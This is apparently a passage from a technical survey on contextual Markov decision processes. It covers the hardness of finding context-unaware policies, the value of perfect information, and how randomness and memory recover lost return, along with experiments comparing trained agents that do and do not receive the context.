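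- Each variable is a state, where the agent's two actions are "true" and "false".
- Each clause is a context, in which the agent visits the clause's three variables one after another.
- The agent earns 1 and is finished as soon as one of its answers satisfies the clause. If none of the three does, it earns nothing.

A policy that depends only on the state must give each variable the same value in every clause, so it defines an assignment of truth values. Its average return is the share of clauses the assignment satisfies. A context-aware policy can satisfy each clause separately, so $\bar V^{*}$ is 1 and the optimality ratio equals that share of satisfied clauses.

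Brown proves in Theorem 9 that for episodes of three or more steps, deciding whether one policy can reach a given average return is NP-complete. A proposed policy is easy to check, but an efficient way to find one would also solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. The same theorem shows that approximating the best average return within a factor of $7/8+\epsilon$ is NP-hard for any $\epsilon > 0$. For policies that depend only on the state, the exact problem is already hard with two steps, because maximising the number of satisfied clauses is NP-hard even when each clause has only two parts.

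The factor comes from a theorem by Håstad (1997), which applies even to formulas that some assignment satisfies completely. Finding a context-unaware policy with a ratio above $7/8+\epsilon$ is therefore NP-hard even when one with no regret in any context exists. But the loss itself is small in these problems. If each clause contains three different variables, random truth values satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average, so the best policy has a ratio of at least 7/8.

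Brown's theorem also covers policies that may change their action with the time step, but the published proof has a gap for this case. To stop such a policy from exploiting the order of the variables, Brown creates six contexts for each clause, one for every order, but this isn't enough. A counterexample has five variables and two clauses for every three of them, one requiring at least one of the three to be true and the other requiring at least one to be false. No assignment satisfies all 20 clauses, because at least three of the five variables must have the same value. But a policy that answers "true" on the first step and "false" on the second satisfies every clause in every order.

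Adding contexts in which the agent visits the same variable on two successive steps repairs the NP-completeness result. One context gives a reward of 1 unless the answers are "false, then true", and another does so unless they are "true, then false". Then only a policy that answers consistently can get a reward of 1 in every context. This doesn't establish the factor of 7/8 for time-dependent policies, because the extra contexts change the average.

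### Improving a policy one step at a time

Because exact solutions are out of reach for large problems, practical algorithms look for good policies instead of the best one. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, start with any policy that may depend on the time step and improve it in repeated rounds:

1. Going forward through the episode, compute $b_{t,c}(s)$, the probability that the context is $c$ and the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$.
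2. Going backward from the last step, choose in each state the action that maximises
$$\sum_c b_{t,c}(s)\,q_{t,c}(s,a),$$
where $q_{t,c}(s,a)$ is the return in context $c$ from taking action $a$ and then following the updated policy.
3. Stop when a round no longer raises the average return.

If the policy is fixed at all other steps, the average return is linear in the action probabilities at step $t$, so choosing the best action there can't lower the return. The algorithm therefore never makes the policy worse, and it stops after finitely many rounds.

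An older algorithm weighted the contexts by their initial probabilities $p(c)$, which ignores the evidence that the agent's position gives about the context. Suppose two contexts are equally likely, and the agent reaches a certain room with probability 0.9 in context 1 and 0.1 in context 2. The left button there gives a reward of 1 only in context 1, and the right button gives a reward of 2 only in context 2. Weighted by the initial probabilities, the right button scores 1 and the left button 0.5, so the algorithm prefers the right button. But the right button adds only 0.1 to the average return, while the left button adds 0.45.

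The algorithm may stop too early if an improvement requires changes in two states at once. For example, let the clauses "$x$ true or $y$ false" and "$x$ false or $y$ true" each have probability 0.4, and "$x$ true or $y$ true" have probability 0.2. Setting both variables to false earns 0.8. Changing either one alone lowers the return to 0.6, but changing both raises it to 1. If the algorithm starts with both set to false, it never finds this improvement.

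Su and Petrik compared the methods on five planning tasks. They computed the policies on one sample of models and measured their average returns on another. The last column shows the average return of an agent that knows the true model and acts optimally in it.

| Task | Averaged model | Coordinate ascent | Context known |
|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 201 | 204 | 210 |
| Pest control, larger set | −704 | −361 | −168 |
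| Pest control, smaller set | −2,147 | −1,067 | −882 |
| Inventory | 323 | 323 | 332 |
| HIV treatment (thousands) | 42 | 42 | 53 |

In pest control, most of the averaged model's shortfall came from a poor choice of policy rather than the missing context. Coordinate ascent recovered 343 points of the 536-point shortfall in the larger set and 1,080 of the 1,265 in the smaller one. In HIV treatment it recovered nothing, although a better context-unaware policy might still exist. In the four larger tasks, coordinate ascent took 2.5 to 15 times as long as solving the averaged model.

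### What knowing the context is worth

Decision analysts call the gain from learning an unknown quantity before acting the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI). For the context, it is

$$\text{EVPI} = \bar V^{*} - \max_{\pi}\bar V^{\pi},$$

where the maximum is over context-unaware policies. It equals the optimality gap of the best such policy. In the three-context example with rewards of 10 and 1, it is 3, and in the penalty example it is 0.81. The HIV figures put it at no more than about 11,000, because coordinate ascent may not have found the best policy. An agent that can infer the context during the episode has less to gain from being told.

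If only the rewards differ between contexts, computing the EVPI means solving one ordinary MDP for each context and one more with the averaged reward. If the dynamics differ, even deciding whether the EVPI is zero can be NP-hard. In the reduction from 3-SAT, the EVPI is zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

*Modeling and Optimizing Resource Allocation Decisions through Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (Demiray, Güneş and Örmeci, 2020) measured the EVPI in a simulated care programme for chronically ill patients. A planner decides which groups receive special care in each period, without knowing exactly how patients' health will develop or how much each outcome is worth. The study used 200 scenarios, with parameters varying by up to 10%, 25% or 50% around a central estimate. The table gives the EVPI as a percentage of the common policy's return.

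| Variation | 5 periods | 10 periods | 20 periods | 30 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.72 | 2.14 | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| Up to 25% | 5.62 | 7.09 | 5.81 | 5.17 |
| Up to 50% | 12.44 | 16.36 | 17.66 | 16.92 |

The average is 7.88%, which corresponds to an optimality ratio of about 0.93. Demiray and colleagues write that the value rises with both the variation and the number of periods. Their figures clearly support this for the variation. The value also rises from 5 to 10 periods, but it doesn't increase steadily after that, and with a variation of 25% it is lower for 30 periods than for 5.

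Part of the measured value of knowing the scenario may come from limited capacity rather than from scenarios calling for different actions. The common policy must keep the expected number of patients in special care below a limit in every scenario, while a planner who knows the scenario must meet the limit only in that scenario.

Demiray and colleagues also measured how much the common policy, which plans for all the scenarios, gains over a policy designed for just one. When the scenarios were most similar, this gain averaged 4.1% over the four horizons, more than twice the 1.9% that perfect information would add. When they varied most, the average gain was 6.7%, less than half the 15.8% that perfect information would add.

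### The most that the context could be worth

The EVPI depends on the rewards, which a designer may not know in advance. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the value of perfect information as the best return with full information divided by the best return without it, maximized over all non-negative rewards. In a CMDP where only the context is hidden, this is the inverse of the lowest optimality ratio that the best uninformed policy could have under any such rewards. The decision makers in the paper remember what they have seen and done.

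In one of their examples, a buyer can't tell whether a used car is good or a "lemon", so they can't reliably buy the good cars and decline the lemons. If only those two outcomes have a payoff, an informed buyer gets both payoffs and an uninformed buyer gets only one, so the value is 2.

In general, the value is the size of the largest group of outcomes where one fully informed strategy can reach every outcome but no uninformed strategy can reach more than one, so it is always a whole number. This value is attained when each outcome in the group contributes 1 to the informed strategy's average return and all other outcomes have a reward of 0. With $k$ outcomes in the group, the informed strategy's average return is $k$ and the best uninformed strategy's is 1.

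Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether this value reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. Their proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which asks how many elements $k$ sets from a given list can cover. They turn it into a decision problem with four moves:

1. Chance picks an element $e$ and hides it.
2. The player picks one of $k$ slots.
3. Chance picks one of the sets that contain $e$ and shows the player which set it is.
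4. The player names an element.

An informed player can reserve each slot for one set, send every covered element to a slot whose set contains it, and then name the element correctly. An uninformed player can't do this for two elements at once, because elements in different slots require different choices in the second move, and for elements in the same slot the player sees the same set but has to name different elements. The largest group of incompatible outcomes is therefore as large as the best coverage. With the sets {1,2,3}, {3,4} and {4,5} and two slots, the first and last sets cover all five elements, so the value is 5.

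The problem becomes easier when there is a fixed limit on how many situations the player can confuse at a time. An algorithm by Berker and colleagues then finds the value in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. In a CMDP where only the context is hidden, the number of contexts is such a limit, but the tree can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

### Learning a policy that works everywhere

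All these calculations assume that the transitions and rewards are known. A learning agent has to discover them, and how hard that is depends on how the environments resemble one another. Malik and colleagues distinguish two conditions for a family of environments with the same states and actions:

- *Weak Proximity*: for every state and action, the rewards in any two environments differ by at most $\xi_r$ and the transition probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$ (in total variation distance). In addition, one deterministic policy is within $\alpha$ of the optimum in every environment when it begins at the starting state.
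- *Strong Proximity*: the same limits apply, but the common policy must be within $\alpha$ of the optimum from every state.

For episodes of $H$ steps, a policy's value differs between two environments by at most $H(\xi_r+\xi_{tr})$, so if the differences $\xi_r$ and $\xi_{tr}$ are much smaller than $1/H$, an agent can learn a good policy in one environment and use it in all the others.

Differences of the order of $1/H$ are enough to make the problem intractable. In Malik and colleagues' Theorem 1, the environments share deterministic transitions and an optimal policy, and only their rewards differ. Yet finding a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's takes a number of queries of the order of

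$$\min\{|\mathcal{A}|^{H},\,2^{d}\},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $d$ the number of features that describe a state and action. (Returns lie between 0 and 1.) The proof uses a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place and the good common path could be any of them.

This is consistent with the result on averaged rewards. Averaging still produces a single ordinary MDP, but its number of states grows exponentially with $H$. Each original environment has a structure that lets a simple search find its best path, but the averaged problem may lack that structure.

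Under Strong Proximity, Malik and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for environments with shared deterministic transitions. It builds a plan one action at a time. At each step, it samples environments, replays the actions chosen so far and tries every possible next action. It adds the immediate reward to an estimate of the best return attainable from the next state, averages the total over the sampled environments and keeps the action with the highest average. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best average return with probability $1-\delta$, apart from errors due to $\alpha$ and the estimates, it samples

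$$n = \frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2H|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}$$

environments per step. For 30 steps, four actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this means about 92 million trials in total, compared with roughly $10^{18}$ possible action sequences.

The earlier example with a door and a side room shows why the algorithm needs Strong Proximity. Suppose the correct button in the side room gives as much return as the door. Leaving through the door is then optimal in both contexts, which satisfies the second part of Weak Proximity. But the best attainable return is equally high after entering the side room, so the algorithm may choose either. If it chooses the side room, its policy must press the same button in both contexts and loses half the return on average. Strong Proximity rules this case out when $\alpha$ is small, because no policy is close to optimal in the side room in both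 contexts.

Malik and colleagues call their positive result preliminary, because real environments rarely have deterministic transitions. They expect that a condition both necessary and sufficient for efficient generalisation lies between the two.

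## What randomness and memory can recover

Most of the policies so far are deterministic and depend only on the current state. An agent that doesn't know the context can do better if it chooses some actions at random or remembers what has happened in the episode. Random choices help when the goals are close together but waste too much time when they are far apart. Memory can recover almost all of the loss, provided the agent discovers the context early and can undo a wrong guess.

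### Two goals on a line

An agent starts at position 0 on a line of integers and moves one step left or right at a time. The goal is at $-L$ or $+L$ with equal probability, and the episode ends when the agent reaches it. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a context-aware policy earns $\gamma^{L}$.

A deterministic policy without memory can't turn back on a line, so it reaches only one of the two goals. Its ratio is 0.5 for every $L$.

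Now let the agent toss a fair coin at every step and turn back whenever it reaches an end without finding the goal. Its value $u(x)$ at position $x$ satisfies

$$u(x) = \frac{\gamma}{2}\big[u(x-1)+u(x+1)\big]$$

between the ends. Solving this with $u = 1$ at the goal gives a return from the start of

$$u(0) = \frac{\cosh(L\theta)}{\cosh(2L\theta)}, \qquad \cosh\theta = \frac{1}{\gamma},$$

where $\theta \approx 0.142$. An agent with memory can simply try one side and then the other. It arrives after $L$ or $3L$ steps, so its ratio is $(1+\gamma^{2L})/2$.

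| Optimality ratio | $L=2$ | $L=5$ | $L=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| One side, then the other (memory) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The coin is better than a fixed direction up to $L=6$ and worse after that. It takes $3L^2$ steps on average to find the goal, compared with $2L$ for the policy with memory, so for $L=10$ it takes 300 steps instead of 20. These extra steps matter less when the discount factor is closer to 1. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the coin's ratio for $L=10$ rises to 0.97.

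A different set of probabilities can't speed up the search much. Any memoryless policy that can cross the line in both directions corresponds to a set of weights $c_i$ on the $2L$ links between neighbouring cells, with the agent choosing each link in proportion to its weight. By a standard result on random walks, a round trip between the ends then takes on average

$$2\Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \frac{1}{c_i}\Big) \;\ge\; 8L^2$$

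steps, and equal weights, which mean a fair coin, achieve the minimum. With memory, the round trip takes $4L$ steps. The fair coin doesn't quite maximise the discounted return, though. For $L=2$, moving outwards from $\pm 1$ with a probability of 0.6 raises the ratio from 0.911 to 0.914.

### One toss or many

The agent could also toss a coin once at the start and keep to the chosen direction. This is a mixture of two fixed policies, and its average return is the average of theirs, so its ratio is still 0.5. A mixture never has a higher average return than the best policy in it.

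A fresh toss at every step allows behaviour that neither fixed policy can produce. The agent may leave a cell to the right on one visit and to the left on the next, so it can recover from a wrong start. This is why the ratio can exceed 0.5.

A single coin toss reduces the worst-case regret. For $L=10$, always going right has a regret of 0.90 when the goal is on the left. Tossing once gives 0.45 in both contexts, while tossing at every step gives 0.65. An agent that has memory and tosses a coin to decide which side to try first has a regret of only 0.08.

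On the line, an agent that tosses a coin once doesn't have to remember the result, because it can tell from its position, but elsewhere it may have to. Suppose an agent makes two moves without observing anything, and must play "left, left" in one context and "right, right" in the other. If it tosses one coin and remembers the result, it succeeds half the time in each context. If it tosses a separate coin for each move, it succeeds only a quarter of the time, and choosing the two moves independently with any other probabilities wouldn't improve its worst case.

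### Memoryless policies when the state is hidden

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed that random choices can help an agent that can't tell states apart. Their example has two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In one state, A earns $R$ and B earns $-R$, and in the other, the rewards are reversed. After each correct action, the agent moves to the other state.

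The returns below are for $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, with the first reward undiscounted.

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees the state | 100 |
| Always the same action | −98 at best |
| Fair coin at every step | 0 |
| A and B in turn | 98 at worst |

The differences between these returns grow in proportion to $R$, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the best random policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one and still arbitrarily worse than a policy that sees the state. Alternating does much better than flipping a coin, but it requires the agent to keep track of time, so Singh and colleagues leave such policies out of their framework. On the line, too, an agent with a clock doesn't need to remember what happened, because it can go right for $L$ steps and then left for $2L$.

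The agent's own actions change the hidden variable in their example, so it is not a context. If the variable stayed fixed throughout the episode, an agent would average zero whether it repeated one action, tossed a coin or alternated. But an agent that remembered its first reward could identify the context from the second step onwards and would average 99.

### Uncertainty that comes from limited training

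An agent may be unsure what to do even when it can see the context. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. A map shows where they are, but the robot has learned to read maps from only a few zoos. It could also look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos the map is always better, because the robot has learned those maps perfectly. In a new zoo, looking through the windows is better if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps.

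The training data $\mathcal{D}$ leave several MDPs possible, with probabilities $P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$. Ghosh and colleagues define the *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observed problem in which each episode takes place in one of these MDPs, drawn according to these probabilities, and the agent isn't told which. They prove that a policy's average return in this problem equals its expected return at test time if the agent's prior beliefs are correct. The best policy for new contexts therefore generally uses memory, and the best policy without memory generally randomizes its actions.

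The paper's main example is a guessing game in which the agent sees an image and has to name what it shows. The agent loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps seeing the same image until it is right or time runs out. A standard deep reinforcement learning method trained on 10,000 images learned to give one fixed answer per image, so on a new image it either succeeded at once or repeated the same wrong guess for the whole episode.

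If the agent believes that label $y$ is correct with probability $p_y$, and guesses it with probability $\pi_y$ each time, the expected number of wrong guesses is

$$\sum_y p_y\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_y}-1\Big).$$

Ghosh and colleagues show that the best memoryless policy is $\pi_y \propto \sqrt{p_y}$. For example, if four labels have probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, this policy chooses them with probabilities of about 0.56, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.06.

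| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always the likeliest label, limit of 20 guesses | 3.8 |
| All labels equally often | 3 |
| Each label in proportion to $p_y$ | 3 |
| Each label in proportion to $\sqrt{p_y}$ | 1.56 |
| Likeliest first, never repeating a guess (memory) | 0.30 |

Guessing each label in proportion to the agent's belief in it is no better than guessing uniformly at random, because the agent tries unlikely labels too rarely. Guessing in proportion to the square root of each belief corrects this, but the policy still repeats labels that have already failed.

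How much randomness helps depends on where the policy uses it. In another of their examples, a tree of left-or-right choices has its goal at either the far left or the far right, and the agent returns to the top after each failure. If each attempt takes ten choices and $\gamma=0.99$, a deterministic policy has a ratio of 0.5, and choosing at random at every choice gives 0.01. Tossing a coin only at the top, then continuing in the same direction, gives 0.91. Memory raises this to 0.95. The coin works much better here than on a line with $L=10$ because the agent restarts at the top instead of having to go back through the cells it came from.

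Techniques that add the same amount of randomness everywhere can therefore fail badly. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for deviating from their combination. The combined policy stays random where the four disagree. On new levels of four Procgen games, it scored higher than a standard method in three games and about the same in the fourth.

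They also prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every possible environment and still be a poor choice. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the environment is one where an action earns 1 per step, and a 1% chance that it is one where the action loses 199 per step. Always taking the action averages −1 per step, which is worse than taking it at random half the time. Never taking it is better still.

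### Tracking the hidden context

In the epistemic POMDP, more training contexts reduce the uncertainty. But if the context itself is hidden, the agent has to infer it again in every episode, however long it has trained. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. A *latent MDP* is a CMDP in which one of $M$ contexts is drawn at random at the start of each episode and not revealed to the agent.

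An agent that knows the model needs to keep track of only its current state and its belief $b_t(m)$ in each context $m$. After action $a_t$, reward $r_t$ and new state $s_{t+1}$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(m) = \frac{b_t(m)\,T_m(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_m(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{m'} b_t(m')\,T_{m'}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_{m'}(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

Here $T_m$ and $R_m$ are the probabilities of the new state and the reward in context $m$. On the line, every step has the same outcome in both contexts until the agent reaches an end. The belief therefore stays at one half and then jumps to certainty.

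Kwon and colleagues note that the best memoryless policy also achieves at least $1/M$ of the return of the best policy with memory. With two contexts and no negative rewards, memory can therefore at most double the return. On the line with $L=10$, memory raises the ratio from 0.5 for a fixed direction to 0.91, close to that limit. With $L=2$, memory adds little to what a coin achieves.

### When memory closes the gap

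How much memory recovers depends on how soon the context shows itself and how long the agent takes to get back. Suppose the agent can identify the context with certainty within $k$ steps and then return to the start within $d$ steps. It can explore, go back and follow the optimal policy for the context it has found. If rewards are never negative, it keeps at least a share

$$\gamma^{k+d}$$

of the attainable return in every context. On the line, $k = d = L$, which gives $\gamma^{2L}$. That is exactly the agent's share when it tries the wrong side first. The bound doesn't depend on how strongly the contexts conflict. With $\gamma=0.99$, it guarantees at least half the return as long as $k+d$ is no more than 68 steps.

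Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove related results for domain randomisation in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They assume that training finds the best history-dependent policy for a uniform mix of simulated environments, one of which matches the real world. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) defines the result of domain randomisation in the same way, but with a general distribution over environments. Assuming a history-dependent policy, rather than one that sees only the current state, fits the common practice of training recurrent neural networks.

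In Chen and colleagues' setting, an episode lasts $H$ steps, and the loss is the difference in total reward from a policy that is optimal for the real environment. The worst possible loss is $H$. They show that:

- if there are finitely many environments and any two differ noticeably in the outcome of at least one action in one state, the loss grows at most like $\log^3 H$;
- without this condition, it grows at most like $\sqrt{H}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

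In both cases the loss per step tends to zero as episodes get longer. This holds for the real environment even though training optimises the average loss across environments. Since no environment's loss can be negative, the loss in any one of $M$ equally likely environments is at most $M$ times the average.

The results also require a bounded *diameter*, meaning that in every environment the agent can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average. Chen and colleagues prove that, without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$.

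A variant of the line shows why. Suppose an undiscounted episode lasts $H$ steps and the agent earns 1 for every step it spends at the correct end. An agent that tries the wrong end first arrives $2L$ steps later than one that knows the context, so it loses $2L$ in reward, however long the episode lasts. But if it couldn't leave the wrong end, it would lose the reward for all the remaining steps.

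### A first step the agent can't undo

If the original line slopes downwards on both sides of the start, so that the agent can't climb back, its first step decides which end it reaches. It has no evidence about the context when it takes that step, so its belief is one half regardless of what it can remember. If it chooses the wrong end, it finds out at the bottom, when it's too late to go back. Every policy that doesn't receive the context therefore has a ratio of 0.5.

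Memory helps again if the agent can learn something before it commits. Suppose a sign $k$ steps away on level ground shows where the goal is. Reading it and returning takes $2k$ steps, so the ratio is $\gamma^{2k}$. This is better than guessing if the sign is at most 34 steps away.

The evidence may also be unreliable. Suppose the agent can take readings at the start. Each reading takes one step and points to the correct side with 80% probability, independently of the others. Every reading that favours one side multiplies the odds for that side by four. A sensible agent stops taking readings once the odds favour one side strongly enough.

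| Lead at which the agent stops | Chance of choosing correctly | Average number of readings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 2.9 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 4.8 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 6.6 | 0.93 |

The best rule is to wait for a lead of three. An agent that always takes the same number of readings and follows the majority does best with seven, for a ratio of 0.90. This is worse than waiting for a lead of three because the agent keeps taking readings when the answer is already clear and stops when the readings are still almost evenly split.

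### Easy to identify but costly to mistake

Benad and colleagues argue that conflicting contexts are easy to tell apart but that confusing them has serious consequences. If the controls may be reversed, an agent can find out with a few movements, but if it draws the wrong conclusion, it does the opposite of what it should. When contexts differ only slightly in mass, they are harder to tell apart, but mistakes matter less. They consider the combined problem of inference and control harder when contexts conflict.

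For example, in the earlier puck task, the agent has to push a puck one metre and loses the square of the puck's distance from the target. Suppose the agent first gets a trial push of strength 1 and measures the result with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1 metres.

If the mass is 0.95 or 1.05, the two possible results are only 0.1 metres apart, so the agent picks the wrong mass about 31% of the time. Each mistake adds about 0.01 of regret, so the average regret is about 0.003. The best common push, which ignores the trial, has a regret of 0.0025. Acting on the likelier mass is therefore slightly worse here than not inferring the context.

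If the direction may be reversed, the two possible results are two metres apart. Random measurement error is almost harmless here, because a measurement would have to be off by ten standard deviations to mislead the agent. But a mistake has a regret of 4, so if the agent is wrong with probability $e$ for some other reason, its average regret is $4e$. Leaving the puck alone has a regret of 1, so inferring the direction is better as long as the agent is wrong less than 25% of the time.

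The argument by Benad and colleagues thus depends on where the errors come from. They mention noise, the short window of recent steps, and the limits of the neural network that interprets those steps. An agent also has no evidence at the start of an episode. How much harm a wrong guess does then depends on whether the agent can undo it. It can push a sliding mass back on the next step, but it may not be able to recover a falling pole.

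### What memory costs in planning and learning

Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, examine how hard it is to compute good policies for maximizing the worst-case return over a finite set of environments, which may also hide part of the state. With unrestricted memory and a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of storage.

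Restricting the agent to its latest observation and a clock makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. For a single partially observed environment, finding the best such policy is NP-complete. For several environments, Bovy and colleagues prove that it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That decision problem defines the class $\exists\mathbb{R}$, which lies between NP and PSPACE.

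The extra difficulty comes from independent coin tosses. The best worst-case policy usually has to be random, and an agent that can't remember a toss can't coordinate its later actions with it. In the example with two unobserved moves, this reduced the success rate from a half to a quarter. Finding the best independent probabilities involves products of unknowns, whereas finding the best mixture of given complete policies takes only a linear program.

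Memory can make planning easier. If the agent observes nothing and there are $n$ environments, $n$ memory states are enough to store which of $n$ action sequences it has drawn, and no policy can do better. The planning problem is then NP-complete, but it becomes $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete if the agent may have only a fixed fraction of that memory, say $0.9n$ states. For partially observed environments in general, the problem remains $\exists\mathbb{R}$-hard even with $n$ memory states.

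Learning such a policy can be harder than carrying it out. Kwon and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one takes a number of episodes of the order of

$$\frac{(SA/M)^{M}}{\epsilon^{2}},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. If $SA=40$, the numerator is 400 for two contexts and 32,768 for five. In their construction, only one sequence of actions produces a reward, in only one context, and wrong sequences reveal nothing.

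The number of episodes needed becomes polynomial if the agent is told the context only after each episode ends. It also becomes polynomial under a set of conditions, one of which is that the outcome of every action in every state differs between any two contexts. The line does not meet that condition, because most of its steps reveal nothing about the context.

A policy with memory may also need many training contexts, because it has to choose an action for every possible history. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat each prostate cancer patient as a hidden context that a doctor has to infer from earlier measurements and treatments. Their general bound on the number of training patients grows with the number of histories. With two possible observations and two actions, there are about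 700,000 histories over 10 visits and about $9\times10^{38}$ over 65, the number of visits in their model. The bound gives a useful guarantee only when there are many times more training patients than histories, but it doesn't show that so many are necessary.

Xie and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by assuming that a policy's return changes gradually with the context. The number of patients needed then grows only polynomially with the number of visits, but it also depends on how many parameters describe a patient. Their model uses four, so halving the error in the bound takes about 16 times as many patients. The assumption is reasonable for growth rates of tumour cells. It would fail if the controls flipped at some threshold, because two almost identical contexts would then require opposite actions.

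## How trained agents compare with and without context

Experiments on trained agents broadly agree with the theory. When similar actions suit every context, an agent that doesn't receive the context does nearly as well as one that does, but it does much worse when different contexts require opposite actions. Trained agents also lose return for reasons the theorems don't cover. Some never find the best context-unaware policy, and others receive the context but use it badly.

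### One task with two sets of contexts

The most direct test comes from Beukman and colleagues, who kept the task the same and changed only the set of contexts. An agent has to keep a number $x$ close to zero by choosing an action $a$ at each step. In the simplest version the context is a single coefficient $c$, and

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + c\,a_t\,h,$$

where $h$ is the length of a time step. An episode lasts 200 steps. Each step earns 1 if $x$ is within 0.05 of zero, less if it is further away, and nothing once it is 2 or more away. The highest possible return is therefore 200. Every test episode starts at $x = 1$.

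In the first experiment, agents trained on contexts 1 and 5 and were tested on contexts from 0 to 10. The context-unaware agent did only slightly worse than one that received the context as an extra input. In the second experiment, agents trained on contexts −5, −1, 1 and 5 and were tested on contexts from −10 to 10. The context-unaware agent failed completely, while the context-aware agents did far better.

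A simple rule shows why the sign matters so much. Suppose the agent always pushes against the error with strength $k$, so that $a = -kx$. Each step then multiplies $x$ by a constant:

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - k\,c\,h)\,x_t.$$

The error shrinks whenever $kch$ is between 0 and 2. The table uses $kh = 0.1$ and leaves out the limit on action size.

| Context $c$ | Each step multiplies $x$ by | Starting from $x = 1$ |
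|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Reaches zero in one step |
| 5 | 0.5 | Within 0.05 of zero after 5 steps |
| 1 | 0.9 | Within 0.05 of zero after 29 steps |
| −1 | 1.1 | More than 2 from zero after 8 steps |
| −5 | 1.5 | More than 2 from zero after 2 steps |

Positive contexts differ only in how far an action moves $x$, so one rule works for all of them, though slowly when $c$ is small. Negative contexts reverse the direction of movement, and changing the sign of $k$ to handle them would make the rule fail in positive contexts. An agent that does nothing stays at $x = 1$ and earns only 10. An agent does better using a rule that works for only one sign of $c$, which earns about half the attainable return.

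The second set of contexts is also broader than the first, but that alone doesn't explain the failure. If the contexts ran from 0 to 20, the same rule would still work at half the strength. Beukman and colleagues link the two experiments to the two parts of their theorem, one on overlapping goals and the other on goals that are far apart.

### Similar scores after much longer training

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, earning one point per step, up to 500. Beukman and colleagues trained agents on poles with lengths of 1, 4 and 6 and tested them on lengths from 0.1 to 10. The context-unaware agent eventually did about as well as the context-aware ones, so a single policy can handle most of this range. But it needed more than 600,000 training steps to average over 400 points, whereas most of the context-aware agents reached that average in under 100,000.

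The paper attributes the delay to interference between contexts. The same push in the same state has different results with a short pole and a long one. An agent that can't tell the poles apart has to learn from seemingly contradictory evidence, even if its final policy suits both.

Beukman and colleagues cite two 2018 studies which found that agents can generalise without receiving the context. Packer and colleagues showed that standard algorithms generalise well in CartPole, and Zhang, Ballas and Pineau reported that training one policy on many varied environments can be enough for impressive generalisation.

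Benjamins and colleagues got a less favourable result in their own version of CartPole. They drew 64 pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75, trained one general agent on all of them without giving it the length, and trained a separate specialist for each length. The general agent scored at least 30 points less on average than the specialists and finished about 40% fewer episodes. The gap in finished episodes looks much worse than the gap in points because an agent that drops the pole shortly before the end loses few points but doesn't finish the episode.

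This experiment doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the missing context, because the general agent also had to learn 64 variants with one network, and the comparison didn't include a general agent that knew the pole length. Beukman and colleagues' agents coped with a much wider range of lengths after long training, so more training might have closed much of the gap. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different learning algorithms.

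As with any estimate based on specialists, the measured gap understates the value of context if the specialists fall short of the best attainable return. But if the general agent falls short of the best context-unaware policy, the gap overstates that value. Both errors can affect the same measurement.

### Body weight, viscosity and pendulum length

Not knowing the context can lower an agent's final score even when the context never reverses the effect of an action. In the Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk, and the context is its mass. Beukman and colleagues trained agents on masses of 5, 35 and 75 and tested them on 200 masses between 0.5 and 100. At the end of training, the context-unaware agent was still worse than the others because it couldn't walk well with both a light and a heavy body.

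The range of masses is very large. In the earlier puck task, where the agent has only one push, using the best compromise push for masses of 5 and 75 would lose 77% of the score. A walking robot should lose less because it can correct its movements at every step, but the forces that suit a heavy body are still too strong for a light one.

Benjamins and colleagues compared agents with and without context on two other tasks. In one, Walker, a two-legged robot moves through a medium whose viscosity is 1 to 2.5 times the default value. Agents that received the context learned faster and more reliably and reached a higher final score. In tests, agents without context failed much more often.

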